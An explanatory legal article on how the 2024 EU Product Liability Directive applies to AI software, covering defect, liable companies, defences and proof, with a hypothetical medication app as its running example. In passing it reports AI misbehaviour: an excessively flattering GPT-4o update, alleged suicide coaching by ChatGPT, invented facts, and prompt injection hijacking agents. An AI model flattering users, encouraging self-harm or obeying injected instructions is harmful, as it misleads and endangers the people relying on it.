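# The 2024 EU Product Liability Directive and liability for AI software

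## What is the directive, and which AI software and companies does it cover?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. It makes companies pay for that harm whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Products already on sale before then stay under the law it replaces, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive). A directive binds the EU's member states rather than companies, so each of the 27 states must pass its own law to put the rules into effect (transposition).

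### Liability without fault

In most claims for compensation between strangers, the injured person has to prove fault by showing that the defendant breached a duty of care, for example by skipping a test that a competent developer would have run. Product liability is strict, or no-fault, liability. It does not depend on the manufacturer's fault or negligence, according to *New Product Liability Directive*, the European Parliament's summary of the reform. A manufacturer that tested its product thoroughly must still pay compensation if the product was defective and hurt someone. The final text of September 2024, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives the reason in Recital 2, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. It presents no-fault liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological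 production fairly.

Although liability is strict, Article 10 requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, chiefly personal injury, damaged property and lost private data.

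The 1985 directive had the same basic structure, but it was hard to apply to software because of its definition of "product", which covered movables and electricity, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* notes. A program on a disc comes inside a movable object, but the same program has no physical form when it is downloaded or run on a distant server. A defendant could argue that electricity was the only intangible thing the drafters wanted to include. A claimant could reply that it made no sense for liability to depend on how the program was delivered. Recital 3 of the new directive lists uncertainty over the word "product" as one of the reasons for the reform, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022.

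### Software, AI systems and related services

Article 4 of the directive adds software to the definition of a product. Under Recital 13, this includes operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems, whether the software is on the user's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does the provider of an AI system as defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI companies but gives victims no right to compensation. The directive covers any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free, so a company's free chatbot is a product, like its paid one.

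The directive does not cover services as such, but it counts a digital service as a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service. It calls this a "related service". Recital 17 gives as examples the live traffic data in a navigation system, a health monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors, and a voice assistant that controls other products. The directive includes such services because they determine the product's safety just as much as its physical parts do. It excludes internet access because a manufacturer has no control over it, although a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops can itself be defective.

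### Information, source code and open-source software

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, or to the "mere source code" of software. For example, a working program supplied by a company is a product, but a code listing printed in a textbook is not.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes such software as code that anyone may access, use, modify and redistribute. A publicly downloadable AI model whose licence restricts what users may do with it might not meet that description. Under the recital, putting code on a public repository is not by itself a commercial supply, and non-profit organisations are presumed not to be acting commercially. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges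 for the software. It also does not apply if users provide personal data in exchange for the software, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

A free tool on a company's website falls between these examples. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner who builds software, would not rely on the exemption for such a tool, because the business setting seems to matter more than the fact that the tool is free. Januschewsky expresses some doubt about this, but the directive's definition of supply includes free supply, which supports that reading.

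Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the exemption protects the volunteer who wrote it.

### Is a chatbot's wrong advice a product or information?

The line between software and information matters most for AI systems whose output is text. The nearest precedent concerns an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours; the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher under the product liability rules. Two lower courts dismissed the claim, and the Austrian Supreme Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

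The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. Defectiveness depends on characteristics inherent in the product, including its presentation and use, and the advice concerned neither. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only the medium that carried it. The 1985 directive did not cover the liability of service providers, though the reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products*, a note in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the answer but not all of the arguments for it.

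In a hypothetical case, a Dutch firm starts selling a medication app early in 2027. The app reminds patients what to take and answers their questions using a language model (an AI system that generates text), which a US company has just released and runs on its own servers. After an update, the app instructs a user to double her dose. She does so and ends up in hospital.

The medication app probably falls under the directive, though the Dutch firm could cite *Krone* in its defence. As in that case, the user was harmed by reading a sentence and acting on it, and recital 13 excludes information. But in *Krone* a human expert wrote the advice, and the newspaper would have been the same physical object whatever text it carried. Here the software generated the instruction, and the app's purpose is to give correct instructions about medicines. A wrong dose is therefore a failure of the product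 in its intended use, which is the kind of inherent characteristic the Court looked for. Recital 13 also refers to software causing damage "through its execution", and recital 17 treats traffic data as part of the navigation system that depends on it, even though traffic data is ordinarily considered information.

Liability is harder to determine when a general-purpose chatbot, asked about rheumatism, repeats the horseradish recipe from an old web page, including the incorrect treatment time. The model generated the text, but its provider has a more plausible argument that it merely passed on information, and no one sold the chatbot as a source of medical instructions. The directive has no rule for this situation. No court has yet applied the directive, and *Krone* interpreted its predecessor, so the boundary will stay uncertain until a case reaches the Court of Justice. A user who lost on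 this point could still bring a fault-based claim under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, was meant to make such claims easier.

### Which companies an injured person can sue

Article 8 sets out who is liable. In the medication case the obvious defendant is the Dutch firm, which manufactures the app. It cannot avoid liability by blaming the US model, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in. The firm would still be liable if it had bought the whole app from a contractor and only put its name on it, since anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer is treated as one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf: a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent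 injures someone, but not for money the agent loses.

The user can also sue the US company. A component is any physical or digital item, or related service, that is integrated into a product or connected with it, and a model that the app calls over the internet easily fits that definition. The US company is liable only if the model was itself defective and made the app defective, and if the connection was within the Dutch firm's control. The connection was within its control, since the firm designed the app around the model. The US company is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the Dutch firm gave it. The two companies might blame each other. The model maker could say that the app sent the model garbled prescriptions, and the app maker could say that the new version of the model misread good ones.

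Control also limits what the app maker is liable for. If the user had copied her prescription into another chatbot, the Dutch firm would not be liable for that chatbot's reply. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by leaving it technically possible or recommending certain brands.

Suing a company in the United States is slow and expensive, so the directive adds defendants inside the EU. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable alongside it. An authorised representative is someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has authorised in writing to carry out specified tasks. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who seems to fit the directive's definition. The importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If the US company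 sells access through an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary may well be the importer. If the Dutch firm buys access directly from California, it is less clear that there is an importer.

If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a business that stores, packs, addresses or dispatches goods. The rule helps someone who buys a foreign toaster, but a cloud service involves no packing or dispatch, so people who use software supplied directly over the internet by a foreign company may have no company within the EU to claim from. EUbusiness was therefore too optimistic when it wrote in December 2024 that victims would always have one.

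Distributors and online platforms are last in line for liability. If the user cannot identify any liable company based in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable only if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was the seller. An app store that clearly shows the Dutch firm's name and passes on its address is therefore unlikely to be liable.

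Using AI does not by itself make a company a manufacturer. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT is not a manufacturer and is liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary liability rules. But the definition of manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds its own AI triage tool and uses it on patients could be liable even if it never sold the tool. A company that substantially modifies someone else's software and then supplies the result could also be liable.

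### Who bears the cost in the end

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. If the user's losses come to €40,000, she can collect the whole sum from the Dutch firm, which can then seek a share from the US company. Whether it recovers anything, and how much, depends on national law and the contract between the two companies, but no contract can reduce what either company owes the user.

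The directive makes one exception to this right of recourse, for small software firms. If the faulty part of the app was a dose calculator from a five-person start-up, and the Dutch firm had agreed in the contract not to pass claims on, the Dutch firm has to bear the loss itself. The exception covers businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or on the balance sheet, counting linked companies. The US model maker would be far too large to qualify. According to recital 54, the exception is meant to protect innovation by small software developers. It does not affect the injured person's claim, since the manufacturer of the whole product is liable to her in any case.

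Germany and Slovakia left this provision out of their draft laws, as the law firm Covington (2025) noted in a June 2026 update to its survey. The German government said that contract law already allows such waivers. If so, the omission changes little for a start-up whose customer has signed a waiver.

### Dates and national laws

The directive dates from 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 8 December 2024, giving member states two years to transpose it into national law. The original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026, changed the wording to "after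 8 December 2026" so that the new directive covers that day.

Most states have been slow. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 in about August 2026:

| Stage in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
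| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since adopted its law, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the government promulgated on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU, are likely to adopt the rules too because the EU has marked the directive as relevant to the European Economic Area.

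National laws should not differ much in substance, because Article 3 requires maximum harmonisation, which means a state may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive except where the directive itself leaves a choice. The Court of Justice held in 2002 that the 1985 directive also left states no general freedom to go further, and according to recital 8, the new article reflects the Court's case law. Jones Day therefore overstates the change in calling it a significant departure from the 1985 directive.

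Denmark's draft law keeps a Danish rule under which a distributor is liable for a defective product unless it proves that neither it nor any company further up the supply chain was negligent. That goes well beyond the one-month rule in Article 8. Denmark relies on Article 2, which preserves national claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. Reed Smith point out that whether this takes the Danish rule outside maximum harmonisation could become an important question once distributors face claims. Denmark's position has support in *Skov*, a 2006 case about contaminated eggs. The Court of Justice rejected a Danish rule that passed the producer's no-fault liability on to suppliers, but it allowed states to make suppliers answer for the producer's fault.

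Suppose that the user of the medication app lives in Austria, that Austrian law governs her claim, and that the Austrian parliament has still not transposed the directive after the deadline. She cannot rely on the directive itself against the Dutch firm. The Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot impose obligations on private parties, and in *Faccini Dori* (1994) it applied that rule against a consumer whose country had not transposed a directive in time.

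She has two other routes. Once the deadline has passed, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The Court of Justice established this duty in *Von Colson* (1984) and applied it to a dispute between private companies in *Marleasing* (1990). The duty does not apply where the wording of the national law rules out such an interpretation. Austria's product liability act of 1988 defines a product as a movable *physical* thing, and an Austrian judge may well find that this definition cannot cover a cloud-based app.

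If that fails, she can sue the Austrian state. Under *Francovich* (1991), a state that has not transposed a directive must compensate people for the resulting loss, provided that the directive was meant to give them rights and that those rights can be identified from its text. A directive that entitles injured people to compensation should meet both conditions. Causation would be harder to prove, because she would have to show that she would have won against the app maker had Austria acted on time. She would therefore have to argue the whole product liability case anyway, but against the state. A late Austrian law could spare her this if it applied retroactively to products sold since 9 December, the starting date in the ministry's draft.

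Even with all 27 national laws in place, courts could interpret the same wording differently. Article 19 therefore requires states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. States do not have to publish first-instance rulings or settlements, so few of the first disputes over AI products may appear in the database for some years. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Its reports must cover costs and benefits, a comparison with other OECD countries, and whether companies can still buy product liability insurance.

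## When is an AI system defective, and how long does its maker answer for it?

An injured person must show that the company's product was defective. Recital 30 of the European Union's final text makes this test objective, so a court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular user hoped for. Surveys of what people actually expect cannot settle that question. Even if most people believed that chatbots never invent facts, not every invented fact would be a defect, and companies could not lower the standard by getting everyone used to bad answers.

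The test concerns safety rather than usefulness, so a translation app is not defective merely because it produces clumsy sentences. However, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. This could matter a great deal for medical AI. An app that checks moles for cancer does not itself injure anyone, but people use it to avoid a late diagnosis.

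### The circumstances that matter most for AI

Article 7 of the European Union's directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective, and lists nine of them. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. The obvious counterpart for AI is over-reliance. A user who stops checking a system's answers because the last hundred were right is behaving predictably, and the developer has to allow for that.

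A product meant for a vulnerable group must meet that group's needs. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) applies this to software for minors. It leaves national courts to decide whether the public may expect a chatbot never to encourage suicide. American courts already face such claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him.

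Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect developers to design software that does not become dangerous. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The European Law Institute concludes that a hazardous ability to learn could itself be the defect. If so, the product was defective on the day of release, even if the harmful behaviour appeared years later.

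The effect of other products on an AI system also matters if the manufacturer could foresee it. For example, if some pharmacies send prescriptions in milligrams and others in millilitres, a medication app has to handle both.

Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. If such a weakness makes an agent less safe than the public may expect, its manufacturer must pay in full, because Article 13 does not let a company reduce its liability by blaming a third party such as a hacker.

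Finally, a court considers recalls and similar safety measures, but under recital 34 these do not create a presumption that the product was defective. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. A claimant could cite such a withdrawal as evidence, but she would still have to show that the update was unsafe.

### Warnings and better models

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Otherwise, any company could avoid liability by displaying a disclaimer. Warnings still have some effect, because the product's presentation and instructions are among the circumstances the directive lists for assessing defectiveness. A notice that a general chatbot is unsuitable for medical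 decisions may lower what the public can expect of it. The same notice on an app sold for managing medicines would contradict the app's purpose and should carry little weight.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or appears later, and recital 35 applies the same rule to updates. Without this rule, claimants could argue that each new generation of AI models made the previous one defective. Because the rule says "solely", a claimant could still use a later model as evidence that a technique known at the time would have prevented her injury.

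### A careful human, a comparable system or the overall error rate?

The directive does not specify how safe an AI system must be. Every system makes errors, and the European Law Institute points out that the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety. A court therefore needs something to compare the system with.

Suppose an AI app checks photographs from 1,000 people with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and doctors examine the same people. The doctors miss 100 cancers, all hard to recognise. The app misses only 60, but 20 of those are obvious cases that any careful doctor would have caught. A rival app misses 45.

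| Yardstick | Comparison | Is the app defective? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate of doctors | 60 missed against 100 | No |
| A careful doctor in each case | 20 misses that a careful doctor would have avoided | Yes, as regards obvious cancers |
| The best comparable system | 60 missed against 45 | Yes |

Several scholars favour judging a system by its overall error rate. Gerhard Wagner in Germany and Mark Geistfeld in the United States both proposed this for self-driving cars in 2017. Machines and people make different mistakes, so a manufacturer judged against a human in each accident would pay for errors only machines make and get no credit for the accidents its product prevents. In the example, the app saves 40 people overall from a missed diagnosis, yet its maker could face 20 claims. The doctors would face none, because their misses were all excusable. That could discourage companies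 from selling a product that saves lives.

The drawback is that the 20 patients would get nothing from the manufacturer. If a doctor had overlooked the same obvious melanoma, the patients could have sued for negligence. It would be strange if strict liability protected them less, and recital 3 lists equal protection of claimants, whatever the technology, among the reform's aims. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), which discusses American law, also uses human behaviour as a reference point. It argues that people use language models without realising that these models invent things in ways a human collaborator would not, so such errors fall short of consumers' expectations.

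Comparison with the best system on the market is the hardest to defend, because it would make every product except the market leader defective, which Article 7(3) seems to rule out. Comparison with ordinary competitors avoids this problem but is of little use for a new kind of product that has no competitors.

The choice is tied to an older dispute about whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, argues that they must, because deciding which precautions the public is entitled to expect requires knowing what those precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has taken this approach to design defects, while the French Cour de cassation has rejected it for medicines. The European Law Institute expects the dispute to last until the EU Court of Justice settles it.

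Until then, a good overall error rate should help a manufacturer but not automatically clear it. The test under the directive is whether the product was safe enough, and a court could find that an app failed this test by missing obvious cancers, especially if more testing or training would have fixed the problem at reasonable cost. Patients whose cancers were hard to recognise would still lose their claims, because that defect did not cause their harm.

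### Defects that arise after release

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This is reasonable for a ladder that rusts because its owner stored it in the damp, but an AI company can keep changing its product after release. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence if the defect results from software, a related service, a substantial modification or a lack of updates needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

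A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the chatbot down. A company that publishes a model for download can argue more convincingly that its control ended on release, since it cannot change the copies on other people's computers. Recital 50 expressly includes defects that arise through machine learning, so a company that lets its system learn from users is liable for dangerous behaviour the system learns.

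Control also affects which date's safety expectations a court applies. For most products this is the date of release, but if the manufacturer keeps control after release, Article 7 uses the date when that control ends. For a chatbot still in operation, that date has not arrived, so a court would presumably apply the expectations at the time of the accident.

Suppose researchers publish a way to hijack a voice assistant, and its manufacturer does nothing. A year later, an attacker uses the method to turn off a family's heating in winter, and the pipes burst. The manufacturer cannot argue that the assistant was safe by the standards of its release date. But if the manufacturer had issued a fix that the family negligently failed to install, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

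Even so, recital 51 states that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. Wagner finds this puzzling, because holding manufacturers liable for missing updates amounts to requiring them to supply updates. The law firm Freshfields likewise describes a de facto obligation to keep AI products in line with current safety standards. Manufacturers will certainly feel that pressure, but the recital still means that a worried owner cannot use the directive to demand a patch, and that a manufacturer that supplies none is not liable under it unless someone suffers harm. An owner who wants the update itself has to rely on other law, such as the EU's rules on contracts for digital content.

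Under Article 16, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. Under Article 17, the right to sue also expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge, unless they have already sued. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, so if a company releases an AI assistant in 2027 and a minor patch makes it dangerous in 2036, victims have until 2037 to sue.

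### Substantial modification and fine-tuning

A substantial modification restarts the ten-year liability period, because the law treats the result as a new product. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act treats a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that expected adaptation is particularly hard to distinguish from substantial modification in agents, whose behaviour can drift while they run.

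Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the directive applies its own test, which has two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. Turning a recipe chatbot into an adviser on heart medicines probably meets both conditions, while giving it a friendlier tone meets neither.

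This test often decides whether a company that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further on its own data, counts as a manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially. A start-up that downloads an open model, trains it on cardiology notes and sells it as a heart adviser is a clear example. Wagner would count any modification that affects the safety of even one part of the product as substantial. A hobbyist who shares a modified model without any commercial purpose is not covered.

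If the start-up instead uses a fine-tuning service run by the model's developer, the developer can also be liable for the modified version, because it authorised the modification and so kept it within its control. The start-up remains liable too, since it sells the heart adviser under its own name. It is less clear whether an open licence that lets anyone modify a model also counts as authorisation. If it did, developers of commercial open models could be liable for changes they never saw.

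A company that has modified someone else's product can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. A mechanic who changed a car's brakes can use this defence if the airbag is faulty. The defence will rarely work for a company that fine-tuned a model, because fine-tuning can influence everything the model produces. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

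### A chatbot launched in 2025 and changed in 2027

A chatbot launched in 2025 falls under the 1985 directive, and minor fixes in 2027 do not change this. But if the company substantially modifies the chatbot in 2027, the result counts as a new product under recital 39, dated from the modification under recital 40, so the new directive should apply. A company that replaces the underlying model with a far more capable one, or lets the chatbot make purchases and control devices, will find it hard to argue that it is still supplying the 2025 product.

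One could argue that a substantial modification does not bring an older product under the new directive, because the rule that such a modification starts a new period appears in Article 17, on the ten-year limit, but not in Article 2, on which products the directive covers, and recitals are not binding. This argument is weak because it would leave a continually updated chatbot under the 1985 directive for as long as it kept its name. Someone who first subscribed in 2027 could even argue that the new rules apply without any modification. For physical goods, EU safety law applies according to when each individual item reached the market, not when the model line did. It is unsettled whether a new subscription to an old service is comparable to a new item.

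### The defences

Besides the defence for later defects, Article 11 protects a manufacturer that did not release the product. If thieves stole an unreleased model and sold access to it, its developer would not be liable. Component makers can argue that the design of the finished product caused the defect, as the US company might in the medication case.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Under recital 49, those requirements must be precisely the reason for the defect, so meeting every applicable rule is not enough. Wagner argues for this narrow reading and notes that the AI Act consists largely of general and procedural requirements, such as transparency and human oversight. An AI company could seldom show that such a rule forced it to build a dangerous product.

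The development risk defence is potentially much broader. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the company's own knowledge. Knowledge that becomes accessible while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts. If users report a dangerous failure of a cloud-based system and it happens again, the developer can hardly claim that the failure was undiscoverable.

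### Can a developer call unexpected behaviour undiscoverable?

Language model developers know that their models sometimes behave unpredictably, but nobody can list in advance every error a model will make. Whether the defence is available depends on whether knowing about this general unpredictability is enough to rule it out.

A developer would argue that the defect is the specific failure, and that knowing models make mistakes is different from knowing that this model will double a dose when a prescription uses a certain abbreviation. If general awareness of unpredictability were enough to defeat the defence, the defence would be almost useless for AI, even though Article 11 makes no exception for AI. The developer would add that Recital 32, which keeps manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour, explains the definition of a defect rather than the defences, and cannot override an article.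 Wagner's general account of the directive supports the developer, since he reads it as limiting liability to reasonably foreseeable harm.

A claimant would reply that the defect is the model's known tendency to produce dangerous output. According to Syed and colleagues, one defining feature of AI agents is that they meet situations their designers did not anticipate. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which concerns invented material in American court filings, argues that fabrication is better understood as a foreseeable engineering risk than as an unforeseeable accident. On this view, a company that releases such a system has accepted a known risk, and recital 32 makes it bear the cost.

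Older cases help the claimant somewhat. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a seller of mineral water whose bottle exploded because of a fine crack. The industry knew that such cracks occurred, even if it could not find every one. The English High Court reasoned similarly in 2001 about blood infected with hepatitis C. In both cases, though, the manufacturer did not know which item was bad. All copies of an AI model are the same, and its developer does not know which input will trigger the failure. A court could treat that as a design flaw, and the German court held that the defence can apply to design flaws.

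The claimant's reading is stronger for familiar kinds of failure, such as invented facts and wrong numbers, which testing can also find. An error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million simulated ones, if the simulations resembled real use. The defence requires that the defect was impossible to discover, not just expensive to look for. The defence remains plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet described.

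The outcome will also depend on the country. Finland excludes the defence for all products, while Germany and most other states keep it, some with exceptions for products such as medicines. Wagner writes that most states disallowed it for at least some products under the 1985 directive, but only Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products. States that want to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could therefore try to exclude the defence for medical AI, though an exclusion for all software would probably be too broad.

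### The medication app

The Dutch firm's app told a user to double her dose. The app is meant to prevent mistakes with medicines, many of its users are likely to be old or ill, and the firm could foresee that they would follow its instructions. A careful pharmacist would not have told her to double the dose. The firm might show that the app prevents far more dosing errors than it causes, which would help its case under a test based on the overall error rate, but a court would probably still find the app defective.

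The firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the error appeared only after an update, because it controlled the update. In Finland it could not raise the development risk defence. In Germany it could, but it would have to prove that no available test would have revealed the error. That will be very difficult, because a wrong dose is one of the first things anyone testing such an app would look for.

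## How can an injured person prove that an AI system was at fault for the harm?

Under Article 10(1) of the European Union's directive, an injured person must prove that they suffered damage, that the AI system was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless. Hospital records or photographs of a burnt kitchen will usually establish the damage. Defect and causation are much harder to prove when the product is an AI system.

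A language model has no equivalent of a broken ladder rung that an engineer could examine after an accident. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, it can answer the same question differently each time, and the company may have replaced it by the time of the trial. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Syed and colleagues expect "defect" to be hard to interpret for complex systems that adapt. The number of companies involved adds to the problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) lists developers, data collectors, annotators and the manufacturers that build AI into their products, among others.

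According to the same study, some experts wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to prove that its product did not cause the harm. The EU chose a milder solution. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence (disclosure), and in five situations they must treat a defect or a causal link as proved unless the company disproves it (a rebuttable presumption).

### Disclosure of evidence

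Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The directive does not define "plausible", but the threshold must be lower than the one for winning the case, because otherwise claimants could get the evidence only when they no longer needed it.

A court may order the disclosure of evidence only to the extent that is necessary and proportionate. According to Recital 42 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this limit should prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant material. A court would probably grant a request for the test results of the version that injured the claimant, but not a request for every email about the product.

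A court can order a company to disclose trade secrets, but it must take the company's interest in secrecy into account. Under recital 45, it can limit the number of people who see a document or attend a hearing, or release only a redacted version.

A company may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying information it already holds. If complaints about wrong doses are scattered across thousands of support messages, a court can order the company to list them. The court can also require the company to present evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort of doing so are proportionate. Without this power, a company could comply by sending the claimant a million lines of unexplained computer logs.

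A company can also ask the claimant to disclose evidence, such as chat history or medical records, if it shows why it needs that evidence for its defence.

### Which records could a court order?

A claimant would probably learn more from the log of her conversation, the instructions the company gave the model, the record of updates, the results of safety tests, and reports of similar failures than from the model itself. The developer will guard the model closely, and she could learn very little from the numbers inside it about why it gave one bad answer. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where they keep such information and how quickly they could collect and explain it. It also warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, so an internal legal memo about a known risk could end up in court.

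The AI Act adds to these records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must document more than published model descriptions usually cover. They prepare this documentation for regulators, but Article 9 of the Directive does not prevent a civil court from ordering disclosure of the relevant parts.

Disclosure covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If a company routinely deletes conversations after 30 days and the user sues after 60, it has no log to hand over. The directive also leaves several matters to national law, listed in recital 43, including disclosure before a lawsuit begins, how specific a request must be, penalties for disobeying an order, and evidence held by third parties. Third-party evidence matters for AI products because the company that sold the product often does not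 hold the records of the model inside it. A claimant can bring those records within the disclosure rule by suing the model's developer as well, but she then risks paying two sets of legal costs if she loses.

An injured person can also seek evidence under data protection law, which lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The Court of Justice held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient may do this even to prepare a lawsuit. A user could therefore get her own conversations with an AI system before she sues, though not the company's test results.

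### The five presumptions

Article 10 sets out when a court must presume a defect or a causal link.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
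| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these is likely |

The presumption for failure to disclose is meant to make companies hand over evidence. Without it, a company with damaging test results might prefer to pay a fine. The presumption should not apply to a company that never had the evidence or deleted it in good faith before the dispute, because Article 9 did not require the company to disclose it.

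Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot lawnmower that drives over a sunbather's foot is a similar case. But the worst errors of AI systems that produce text often look like good answers. A medication app that recommends 50 tablets at once has obviously malfunctioned, but there may be a medical reason for recommending two instead of one.

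The presumption of a causal link depends on whether the damage is typical of the defect, and under recital 47, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. This helps when the harm is familiar, such as an overdose after a wrong dose, but is less useful to the first people who suffer a new kind of harm, such as a psychological illness they attribute to months of conversation with a chatbot.

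Lawyers disagree about whether a claimant can combine these presumptions. Svensk Försäkring, the Swedish insurers' association, argues that she can do so only when proving her case is excessively difficult, because only Article 10(4) expressly lets a court presume both the defect and the causal link. The presumption about typical damage applies only where the defect "has been established", which might exclude a merely presumed defect. The insurers have a point about the wording, but their reading would weaken the penalty for withholding evidence. A company that hid its test results would still win if the claimant could not prove causation without them. The better view is that a presumed defect is established if the company fails to rebut it.

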